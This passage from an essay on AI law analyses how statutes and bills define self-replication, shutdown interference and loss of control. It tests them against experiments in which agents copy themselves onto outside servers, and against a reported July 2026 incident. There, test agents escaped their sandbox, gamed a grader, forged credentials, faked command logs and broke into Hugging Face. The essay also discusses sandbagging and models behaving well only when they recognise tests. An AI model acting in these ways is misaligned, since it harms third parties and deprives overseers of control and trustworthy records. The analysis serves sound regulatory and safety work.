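
SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is about 140 times higher. The Qwen models in Palisade's tests probably fall below it too. If Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a hospital's server and installed Qwen there, the weights clause would not cover the incident even if Claude met the threshold, because the weights that moved would not be Claude's.

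Published weights raise another problem. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from the public site where anyone can get them, instead of copying them from its own machine. The researchers had not suggested this. The result was a working copy on a machine whose owner hadn't agreed to it, even though nobody had exfiltrated any weights.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act made the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. One advantage of the word "escape" is that it doesn't require a finding about the system's purpose, since an animal escapes whether it planned to or found the gate open. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to SB 53, so the word belongs to the bill's history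 rather than to New York's current rule.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to describing replication. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system "attaining without such authorization access to the model weights of such technology". This covers a system that gains unauthorized access to its own weights, even if it never copies them, but not a human thief or GLM-5.2 spreading Llama. It also doesn't cover an agent that has permission to read the weights, for example to install them on new machines, and makes copies nobody asked for.

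The wording around that item may add a mental element. The system must be pursuing "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator", which includes several things, among them access to the weights. If the overnight agent copies its weights to a faster server to finish the invoices, it is pursuing the goal its operator gave it, so the company could argue that there was no loss of control. The sponsors probably meant each item on the list to be sufficient on its own, and they could make that clear by defining the scenario as any one of the items.

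The IDAIS-Beijing statement of 2024 has no legal force, but it is the only one of these texts that is directly about replication. It states that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Copying here includes both making exact copies and creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so the statement covers replication even when no weights are copied.

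The statement doesn't specify which human must approve. A criminal who writes the harness for a worm and tells the worm to spread has given it explicit approval and assistance. In all the 2026 tests above, people told the systems to replicate, so arguably none of them crossed the statement's line. The rule should require approval from somebody entitled to give it.

### Five elements

A definition can use five questions to separate self-replication from ordinary copying. The table lists the answers for scaling software and for the overnight agent's second copy.

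| Question | Scaling software | The overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is the copy made of? | The whole model | The harness and instructions, perhaps the weights |
| Who or what starts it? | A program following an engineer's rule | The agent |
| Where does it run? | On the company's machines | On a server that nobody at the company has heard of |
| Who permitted it? | The company, up to a set number | Nobody |
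| Who can stop it? | The company, at once | Whoever finds it |

Most statutes define a copy only by its "weights", which is too narrow. In the network that Guan and colleagues built, a machine without a suitable chip held only the agent's program, yet it went on attacking other machines. Wiping the weights from one captured machine might not stop the agent there if it could send its queries to another machine.

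A language model can't normally read its own weights, so it can't copy itself as a program copies a file. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) investigates whether a model can instead write out the code that defines an offspring, the code that trains it and the text to train it on, so that the offspring can do the same. The models tested have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, and the simplest are trained only to repeat this loop, so they pose no threat. But a law about access to weights would not cover a larger model that used the same method.

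Even the number of copies can be unclear. According to The Dispute Index, Anthropic's researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about one word every three or four seconds. No single box could run the model, but together they ran one copy. Under a definition that counted each infected machine as a copy, there would be 15 copies instead of one.

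It is easier to judge whether a system carried out the copying, whoever suggested it, than whether it acted on its own initiative. A human prompted the first agent in Palisade's chain, but the agents chose how to carry out every later step, and the third copy came from a machine that no person had touched since the start. A definition restricted to copies that a system makes "on its own initiative" would exclude this chain and bring back the argument about the system's intent.

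A copy's location is only weak evidence of whether it is forbidden, because a copy on a rented server abroad may be allowed and one hidden on the company's own network may not be. Permission matters more, and two parties have to give it. The company that runs the agent decides whether there should be another copy, and the owner of the computer decides whether it may run there. A worm's author can permit the copying but not the use of other people's computers. An engineer who lends an agent her laptop may be able to permit only the use of the laptop.

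The danger a copy poses depends mostly on whether anyone can still stop it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that authorities might be able to intervene if only a limited group had obtained a dangerous model's weights. Even then, verifying that nobody had copied them further would be extremely difficult. The paper also accepts that some systems able to replicate might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. An unstoppable copy of a system that only processes invoices is mostly a nuisance, so a definition that covers it suits a reporting rule better than a criminal offence.

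### Six difficult cases

Each of these cases changes something about the overnight agent or the company that runs it.

The agent divides the invoices among five sub-agents. Each runs the same model on the company's account and stops when it has finished. Many commercial agents already work this way. The sub-agents are copies in any ordinary sense, but the operator can see and stop them, and chose a product that uses them.

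The agent makes a rented copy of itself by opening an account with the company that provides its model, paying with its employer's card, and giving the new agent its harness and instructions. The provider already runs the model, so no weights move and nobody gains access to them. The new agent keeps running after the engineer shuts down the first one.

An agent could use its own answers to train a smaller model on a rented server. This is distillation, which means training one model on another's output so that it acquires similar abilities. The early New York bill treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. Its clause on weights would not have covered the distillation itself, because the original weights do not move. Another item on its incident list, a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", might have covered it,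 but only with evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

*Copied memory and instructions.* The agent sends its notes to a different company's model, which takes over the work. In one of Anthropic's experiments, small models set up a working model in 45% of attempts at first, and in up to 84% once later copies could read earlier copies' notes. An agent that only leaves notes for a colleague is doing its job, but it replicates if it also starts the system that will act on them.

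If a thief steals the weights and runs them at home, this is not self-replication, because the agent did nothing. But the developer has lost control of the weights as completely as if the agent had copied itself.

*Broad deployment rights.* A company lets its agent manage its servers, including the ones that run the agent. On a busy night the agent starts 40 more copies of itself. It has the passwords and is allowed to read the weights, but nobody told it whether it could start more copies.

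| Case | Exfiltration of weights (FRONTIER Act; SB 53 if someone is hurt) | Access to its own weights (Kill Switch Act) | Copies itself without human approval (IDAIS) | Should it count as forbidden replication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | No | No | Depends on how explicit approval must be | No |
| Rented copy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation | No | No | Yes, if the new model is as able | Yes, without permission |
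| Copied memory | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if it starts the new system |
| Thief's copy | Yes | No | No | No, but the developer should report it |
| Broad deployment rights | Probably not | No | Probably | Depends on the limits set in advance |

The statutory wordings fit theft well but don't fit an agent that copies itself, probably because their drafters were thinking about spies. The IDAIS wording does better, but it requires approval without specifying what the approval must cover, which makes it hard to distinguish an agent that copies itself to do its assigned work from one that is escaping human control.

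The company has to decide how many copies the agent with deployment rights may start. An engineer who sets up scaling software enters a maximum number of copies, partly because each one costs money. If she had given the agent a similar limit, say 20, anyone could see from the logs that it had started too many. Without a limit, a regulator would have to decide afterwards whether 40 copies was reasonable.

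### A draft clause

A reporting rule could ask the five questions without inquiring into what the system wanted:

1. An AI system replicates without authorisation if it starts a copy of itself, or arranges for one to start later, and the copy lacks the permission described in paragraph 3. It does not matter who asked for the copy or why the system made it.
2. A copy is a system that carries on the first system's work or instructions and uses its weights, a model trained mainly on its output, its harness or its memory. Altered versions count, and one copy may run across several computers.
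3. Permission must come from the operator and from whoever controls the computer or account on which the copy runs. It must limit the number of copies, where they run and for how long. A general right to use computers, accounts or weights is not enough.
4. The operator must keep a list of running copies and be able to stop each of them without its cooperation. A copy becomes unauthorised when the operator can no longer stop it.
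5. The operator must report unauthorised replication. A developer must also report any unauthorised movement of unpublished weights out of its control, whoever moved them and whether or not anyone was hurt.
6. Tests are exempt while every copy stays on computers that the tester controls.

Scaling software, standby copies and the five helpers are all allowed, because an engineer can permit them in advance with a single setting. A backup isn't a running copy, so it needs no permission unless the system has arranged for it to start. The burglar's copy falls under the fifth paragraph. An employee who opens a weights file and then closes it doesn't have to report anything.

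The second paragraph treats Claude's installation of Qwen as a copy because the new system received the harness and the same instructions. Calling this self-replication stretches the word "self", but whether the agent installed its own model or a different one would make little difference to the owner of the captured server. The paragraph doesn't cover an agent that only asks another company's model to translate a letter.

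The exemption for tests would have covered Palisade's chain, even though it ran on rented servers in four countries. A rule requiring a sealed network would have made the experiment reportable. The exemption ends as soon as a copy reaches a machine outside the experiment, because that is when the authorities would most want a report.

The largest gap is that some systems have no operator to report them. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm runs an openly available model on hijacked machines, so no company can cut off its access. Whoever released such a worm would be unlikely to report it. The contaminant offence would apply to that person, if found. The machines' owners might report a break-in without knowing that an AI system was involved. Requiring cloud providers to look for unexplained model servers would help a little, but it would not detect worms running on television boxes.

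The phrase "trained mainly on its output" will also cause disputes. A lot of text on the internet now comes from language models, and later models learn from it. The first paragraph excludes those later models because no system started them. The harder case is when an agent publishes thousands of its own answers in a convenient format and a stranger then trains a model on them. The clause doesn't cover this either, because a person started the new model.

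The same gap lets an agent replicate by persuading someone to copy it. It might tell the engineer that the server is about to fail and ask her to start a second copy somewhere else. Her decision is an ordinary one if the warning is true, but if it is false, she has given permission she would otherwise have refused. The clause should therefore add that permission obtained through a materially false statement doesn't count.

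Copies may also drift from the original. In Palisade's runs the agents set up each replica a little differently, and a system that also altered its weights and rewrote its notes might have little in common with the original after ten generations. A court should therefore compare each copy only with the system that directly started it. An operator could then be responsible for the tenth generation without anyone having to show that it resembles the original agent.

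## Should the law name what a system does, tends to do or could do?

The draft clauses on shutdown and copying cover what a system has done, such as editing its stop script or starting a copy. A legislature that wants to act earlier can instead target what a system often does or is able to do. None of the three options requires a finding about intent, but some cover far more systems than others.

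### Events, tendencies and capacities

An *event* is something a system did on a particular occasion, such as the overnight agent editing its stop script on Tuesday. A *tendency* is something a system does in some share of cases, as when the agent edited the script in 62 of the 100 invented reruns. A *capacity* is something a system could do, whether or not it ever has. The agent could edit the script on any other night, because it can write scripts and has permission to change that one.

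Laws about dogs have used all three approaches. In California, owners generally have to compensate anyone their dog bites, even if it had never bitten before. In many other states, liability has traditionally depended on whether the owner knew that the dog tended to bite. Britain restricts whole types of dog, including pit bull terriers, because of what they could do, even if the individual dog is gentle.

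A capacity rule, which covers AI systems based on what they could do, can prevent the first harmful incident, but it also covers many systems that would never cause one. An event rule, which covers systems based on what they have done, applies only after someone has been harmed.

The present tense can leave unclear whether a drafter means what a system does, tends to do or could do. "A dog that bites" may have bitten once or may bite often, and "a system that resists shutdown" is ambiguous in the same way. What a system could do is also ambiguous, because it depends on the system's surroundings. The model behind the overnight agent, for example, could not edit any script if the operator ran it in a chat window with no tools.

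### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

S. 5493, the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the clearest example of capacity wording. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in January unless this Congress passes it, but a later bill may reuse its wording. Del Schlangen's November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that Casar wants the next Congress to pass a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When asked how that ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493.

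The Sanders bill's permanent ban on superintelligence covers systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks and systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. As Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department has staff and rules.

A further ban could affect many more systems. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and a company's internal use would count as deployment. The bill lists six such characteristics, and Reason and Roll Call together name five. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors' first announcement gave as an example of what the bill would ban.

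| Precursor characteristic | A useful system that might have it |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | A coding assistant in a university laboratory |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | A security firm's tool for testing its clients' networks |
| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A tutor for graduate students in chemistry |
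| Deceiving humans | A program that plays a suspect in police training |
| Modifying its own functions | An agent that rewrites its instructions when a user corrects it |
| Subverting shutdown commands (probably) | An agent that manages a company's scheduled tasks |

According to Cappelletti, the prison terms of up to 20 years would apply only in some cases. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. Recklessness is enough for a criminal penalty, according to Reason. An engineer who suspected that her model could hack past its restrictions and released it without checking could therefore be guilty, even if she hoped it couldn't.

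### What "could lead to" adds

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. If the list is complete, the phrase only explains why Congress chose those six. If the six are examples, the phrase determines what else qualifies, and it might cover a longer memory or better reading of diagrams, since either could eventually contribute to superintelligence. The phrase specifies no probability or time period.

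It could also narrow the list, so that deceiving humans counts only if the particular system's ability to do so could lead to superintelligence. A poker bot would not count, because its ability to bluff could not lead there. A defence lawyer would argue for this reading, and it best fits the bill's purpose. But before convicting anyone, a jury would have to forecast how AI will develop, which experts disagree about.

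### The case for acting before harm

Sanders and Casar argue that waiting for harm may mean waiting too long. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and hacked other companies. It compares the proposed prison terms with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A law that covers only what a system has already done is useless against the worst outcome, because if a system disempowers humanity, no court will be left to hear the case.

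The law already punishes people for owning some things because of what those things could do. American federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" automatically, so an owner can commit a crime without firing it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the owner knew his rifle had the features that made it a machine gun.

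That rule is workable because an examiner can test a rifle in an afternoon and because automatic fire has few civilian uses. Most of the precursor characteristics are different, because they involve abilities that also have legitimate uses. An AI agent that is good at editing scheduled tasks can also edit the one that stops it. Much of what a system needs to avoid misleading people, such as a good idea of what they will believe, would also help it mislead them. Help with designing a nerve agent is closer to the machine gun, although even there it takes some work to distinguish such help from general chemistry.

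The sponsors also say that they are holding the companies to their own promises. Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause or delay its models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta have said they would halt development in similar circumstances. That is a fair point, but those promises apply only when a model has a dangerous capacity and the safeguards are inadequate. The precursor ban, as Reason describes it, depends only on the capacity, so a developer would be guilty even if it had an excellent off switch.

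### Would it ban systems already in use?

Reason argues that it would, citing the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because of the use of AI in research. People could debate whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

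A supporter could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it, not just writing code for people who choose the experiments. Courts also give little weight to press releases when they interpret a statute. But this reply addresses only one of the six characteristics, and any one of them makes a system illegal.

A bolder reply is that the bill should cover the most advanced current systems, since the sponsors believe that companies are losing control of them. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors evidently expect to find some. But Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs. The size threshold of 10^25 operations supports his assurance as far as the pause is concerned, but not if the precursor ban also covers smaller systems.

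Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far, though he supports an AI agency and accepts that a pause of some years may be necessary (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). His objection to permanence is stronger against a ban on what a system could do than against a ban on what it does, because better controls might make a capacity safe in ten years, but an agent that disables its off switch without permission will still be a problem.

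### When a criminal law is too vague

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a criminal law can be void for vagueness if people have to guess its meaning or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can apply it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier violent felonies. The law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and the part struck down added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury".

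The trouble was that judges had to estimate the risk in an imagined ordinary case of a crime, instead of looking at what the defendant had actually done, and also had no clear idea how much risk was enough. The Court added that statutes applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct are generally valid.

"Could lead to" has much the same two defects if it is the operative test. A judge would have to estimate what a characteristic might lead to, without being told how likely the result must be. A complete list of six characteristics would be much safer, and Congress could make the list complete with the words "means only the following".

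Courts tolerate more vagueness in a law that requires a guilty state of mind, because people who know they are doing wrong can less easily claim that the law surprised them. A recklessness requirement does little to protect developers from vagueness here. A leading developer tests its models for hacking and publishes the results, so it already knows they have this capacity, but it can't know whether a court will decide that the capacity "could lead to" superintelligence.

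Vagueness and breadth are different faults, though, and arguing that the bill is too broad weakens the argument that it is vague. If current models plainly automate AI research, the bill clearly covers them, and a defendant whose own conduct is plainly covered generally cannot complain that the law is vague as applied to others. Congress may pass a clear law that bans many things, so the companies would have to take their complaint about breadth to voters rather than judges.

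### Sherman's "may possess" and Khanna's planned ban

Representative Brad Sherman proposed even looser wording in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would expand a definition in a House bill to cover any AI process that "may possess" certain properties, including "one or more indicator properties of" self-preservation or "shutdown avoidance". The amendment does not appear to have become law.

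This phrase covers any process that has, or might have, a sign of avoiding shutdown, even if the process does not or cannot avoid it. An agent that asks "Are you sure? The payroll transfer is half done" arguably shows such a sign, and any untested agent may have one. Sherman's list also includes "instrumental goal presentation", probably an error for "preservation", and a court would have to decide what Congress meant by it.

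Wording about what a system could do usually avoids questions about the machine's mind, but Sherman's wording reintroduces them. His list also includes signs of "ambition" and of "self awareness". The latter covers both "self referencing consciousness" and the capacity to maintain an internal model of oneself over time, which a factory robot does when it tracks the position of its own arm.

*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a separate research bill that would fund work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology on monitoring AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication. As with S. 2938, such words do less harm in a bill of this kind.

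Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act comes closer to naming what a system does. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would outlaw recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. It would also outlaw models that "on their own" change their main goals or the means of containing them or switching them off. On 29 September, Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also treated the bill as forthcoming.

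The overnight agent would probably violate this ban by editing its stop script, while an agent that was merely able to edit one would not. But the present tense in "models that change" is again ambiguous, so a developer wouldn't know whether one edit in a million runs makes its model illegal. "On their own" again makes it hard to decide who took the initiative, for example if a manager had told the agent to keep the job running whatever happened.

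Khanna's criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches or logging, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. Because people commit these acts, a prosecutor can prove the mental element in the usual ways. The final text would need an exception for authorised maintenance, because engineers also switch off logging for routine reasons.

### The tendencies in the EU's code

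The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists capacities and tendencies separately. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most powerful models includes among the capacities evading human oversight, self-replicating and automating AI research. Its tendencies, which it calls "propensities", include:

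- using capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive;
- harmful resistance to having goals modified;
- colluding with other AI systems;
- acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that would bind a person in the same position.

Several of these features overlap with the precursor characteristics, and they are no more precise, but they have different consequences. A company that has signed the code must consider them when it identifies its model's risks, then assess and reduce the serious risks. It doesn't break any rule merely because its model can deceive somebody.

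The code is right to list capabilities and tendencies separately. Two models may be equally able to disable an off switch, but one may do so in half its runs and the other almost never. Only a measure of tendency distinguishes them, and the second model is plainly the better one to buy. However, the code sets no maximum acceptable rate for any tendency.

### What a clean test can prove

A legislature could set a maximum, such as interfering with shutdown in no more than 1% of runs. A developer then runs its model 300 times and sees no interference. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing nothing in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

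$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that interferes in 1% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing a 300-run test without an incident.

If customers used the model a million times, a 1% rate would produce 10,000 incidents. To show with 95% confidence that a million uses would produce no more than about ten, the developer would need some 300,000 test runs without an incident. That is feasible for short automated tasks but very expensive when each run takes an agent all night.

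When some runs do go wrong, the result depends on who has to prove what. Take the 1% limit and 300 runs again:

| Incidents in 300 runs | What the test shows at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is below 1% |
| 1 to 6 | Neither |
| 7 or more | The rate is above 1% |

If the developer has to prove that its model is safe enough, the model fails after a single incident. If the regulator has to prove a violation, the developer can keep selling the model after six incidents, twice the number expected at the limit. A statute that states a rate without assigning the burden of proof therefore doesn't settle what happens to a model with one to six incidents. More runs would narrow this range, so whoever bears the burden should be allowed to extend the test, provided that they announce the new number of runs in advance. Otherwise a developer could keep testing until a lucky stretch brought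 the average down.

### Why "ever displays" covers nearly everything

A ban on any system that "ever displays" a behaviour sets the maximum at zero. Suppose that four models interfere with shutdown at the invented rates below. If each rate stays constant, the chance of at least one incident grows as follows:

| Model | Rate of interference | Within 10 runs | Within 100 runs | Within 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
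| Model A | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| Model B | 4% | 34% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| Model C | 8% | 57% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |
| Model D | 60% | 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The worst model interferes 60 times as often as the best, but an "ever displays" rule puts both in the same category after a thousand runs, which a popular model completes very quickly. The rule would also give developers a reason to test less, since a company that stopped after ten runs would probably have nothing to disclose about the best model. A 5% limit would separate the first two models from the others.

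In practice, the precursor ban may come close to an "ever displays" standard. One successful hack is enough to prove that a system has the capacity to hack. A developer cannot prove that a system lacks this capacity with any number of failed attempts, because a cleverer prompt might later succeed.

An average rate can also hide differences between situations. If Model A's 1% comes from a test that used 25 scenarios equally often, the model may have interfered in 25% of the runs in one scenario and never in the others. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would then see interference far more often than 1% of the time. Running one scenario 300 times gives a better estimate for that situation but reveals little about any other. A legal limit therefore has to specify the test situations as well as the maximum rate, or let a regulator choose the situations and keep some secret.

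### When a model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Models can sometimes recognise an evaluation, and a model that behaves better when it recognises one will appear safer than it is.

Suppose a model recognises 240 of 300 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 60 tell us about real use. If the model behaves well in those too, the formula gives an upper limit of 4.9% instead of 1%, or about 49,000 incidents in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, the formula gives no limit, and running three million more tests would not help. Evaluators normally don't know how many tests a model has recognised. Its written reasoning may mention that it recognised a test, but a model can react to a test without mentioning it.

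Tests of capacity have a related weakness. A model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and its developer may then honestly report that the model can't do something it can. Event rules avoid both problems by relying on records of real use, but only where logs exist and somebody reads them. A regulator applying these rules must also decide whether something that happens during a test counts as an event.

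The best way to measure a tendency is to monitor the system in use. A developer could take a random sample of real tasks each month, check the logs for interference or false reports, and calculate how often they occur. The model cannot identify the sampled tasks, because the developer chooses them afterwards. Customers may object to people reading their work, so an automated check, which would make some errors of its own, would have to review most of the sample. The first month's figures would also arrive only after release, which is too late for a system that could do irreversible damage.

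### Choosing a target for each behaviour

A capacity rule suits shutdown resistance and self-replication better than deception, because an operator can often remove the capacity for those two without changing the model. The overnight agent can't edit its stop script if the script is on a computer it has no permission to use, and it can't rent a server to copy itself to without a payment card. An operator can't remove the capacity for deception in the same way, since any system that can write to people can write something false, so it is more sensible for a deception rule to target how often the system does so.

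A civil rule for release could be worded like this:

1. Before release, a developer must test whether the system, with the tools and permissions it will have in use, can disable an off switch or start copies that nobody has authorised.
2. If it can, the developer must remove the permission or add a control that works without the system's cooperation, and test again.
3. For misleading statements, the regulator must set a maximum rate for each type of use, taking into account the number of uses and the harm that one incident could cause.
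4. The developer must show by a set number of test runs that the system is below that rate, and must keep measuring the rate on a random sample of real tasks.

The first two paragraphs treat a capacity as something to fix, so a coding assistant that could rewrite its stop script is legal once the script is out of its reach. They also restore the safeguards that the companies' promises depended on and that the precursor ban leaves out. An agent may still find a route that the developer's test missed, such as a forgotten password in an old file. The developer would have obeyed the rule, but the event would still be reportable under the clauses on shutdown and copying.

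The rule is weakest against models whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads one can give it whatever tools and permissions they like. "In use" would then have to mean any use the developer could reasonably foresee, and the developer could not remove permissions that others had granted. A legislature that fears what such a model could do has to regulate the release of the weights. That requires a test of the model's own capacities, with all the difficulties of a "could" definition.

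## Would the definitions have covered OpenAI's July 2026 escape incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to hack certain software, but not Hugging Face's. The incident also involved a good deal of deception, but no reported injuries. Whether it would have been covered depends heavily on the definition.

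### What happened

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a known software flaw, which it must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the tests without its usual filters against hacking to measure the most its models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server.

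The tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and some of them are probably impossible. Agents stuck on one of these tended to look for a way to cheat. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents later discussed with one another.

- *May.* During training, agents that couldn't reach files they needed began leaving each other notes on the package server. On 26 May, agents in a separate research run found the login details of several Hugging Face users in public and used them to create files there.
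- *26 June to 7 July.* Agents in an ExploitGym test took over the package server. Staff investigated an alert on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The server failed on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing three days later.
- *8 and 9 July.* Agents found a new way onto the internet and set up another message board. They then broke into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service.
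- *10 to 13 July.* Using more login details that they had found in public, agents got into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, took further passwords and downloaded four private collections of code.
- *16 to 21 July.* Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing which AI model was responsible, as Willison recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, which that day had also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

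The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and its technical report gives no figure for the cost to anyone.

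The word "escape" can mislead. The headline of Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, suggests that the models themselves got away. The agents sent commands to outside computers, but OpenAI doesn't describe any of them copying their weights there.

### What the accounts disagree about

OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

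The main disagreement is over the agents' motive. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym and said they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked. Within hours, agents on the message board had found a way to generate the flag for any task, but they expected the grader to check the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

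Both motives were common. Among 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, about 60% mainly sought information about the grader, and about 30% mainly sought solutions or records of other attempts. These figures are rough because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the records and had no time to check the classification closely. They also couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

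The accounts also differ on concealment. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its graders or monitors. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. In one, an agent appears to run a harmless command, but a different command runs. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors rely on other logs. In both accounts, the agents were mainly trying to fool automatic graders, and only rarely people.

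### The definitions applied

Of these five texts, only California's SB 53 was in force at the time. The final list of incidents in New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53's. The table assumes that both models exceed the size thresholds. OpenAI hasn't said how much computation it used to train the research model, but describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Text | Kind of incident | Covered? | Reason |
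|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Access to or theft of weights, causing injury | No | No reported injury, and OpenAI describes no theft of weights |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | No reported losses near 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| SB 53 | Loss of control, causing injury | No | No reported injury |
| SB 53 | Deceiving the developer | Arguable | Agents forged credentials to get past OpenAI's controls, but the added risk of a catastrophe is debatable |
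| RAISE Act | The same four kinds | As for SB 53 | The Act was not yet in effect |
| FRONTIER Act | Access to or theft of weights | No, on OpenAI's account | OpenAI describes neither |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control | Probably | The bill requires no injury, but doesn't define the term |
| FRONTIER Act | Deceiving the developer | Arguable | As for SB 53 |
| Kill Switch Act | Interference with shutdown | No, on OpenAI's account | OpenAI describes no resistance when it stopped the tests |
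| Kill Switch Act | Unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Unknown | No reported deaths, but no published figure for the cost |
| Kill Switch Act | Concealment from monitoring | Probably, unless exempt as testing | Agents faked records of their commands |
| Kill Switch Act | Loss-of-control scenario | Unclear | Depends on what the agents' goal was, and on the testing exemption |
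| S. 2938 | Breaking instructions or rules, or exceeding the intended scope | Yes | The instructions allowed agents to use only one flaw in one target |
| S. 2938 | Altering rules or safety constraints | Yes | Agents gave themselves administrator rights |
| S. 2938 | Pursuing unintended goals | Unclear | Depends on what the agents' goal was |
| S. 2938 | Subverting oversight or shutdown | Probably | Agents faked records of their commands |
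| S. 2938 | Unpredictable behaviour "harmful to humanity" | Doubtful | The harm fell on a few companies |
| S. 2938 | Scheming | Probably | The faked records count if deceiving a grader deceives its operators |
| S. 2938 | Threat to critical infrastructure | Doubtful | Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure |

Only SB 53's item on deception might have required a report. The agents defeated OpenAI's controls with a forged credential, which is a fairly clear "deceptive technique". The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI could argue that the agents caused far less than $1 billion in damage. But its technical report describes groups of such agents as "a dramatic shift in offensive attacker capability", which would make it awkward for OpenAI to deny that the incident showed a materially increased risk.

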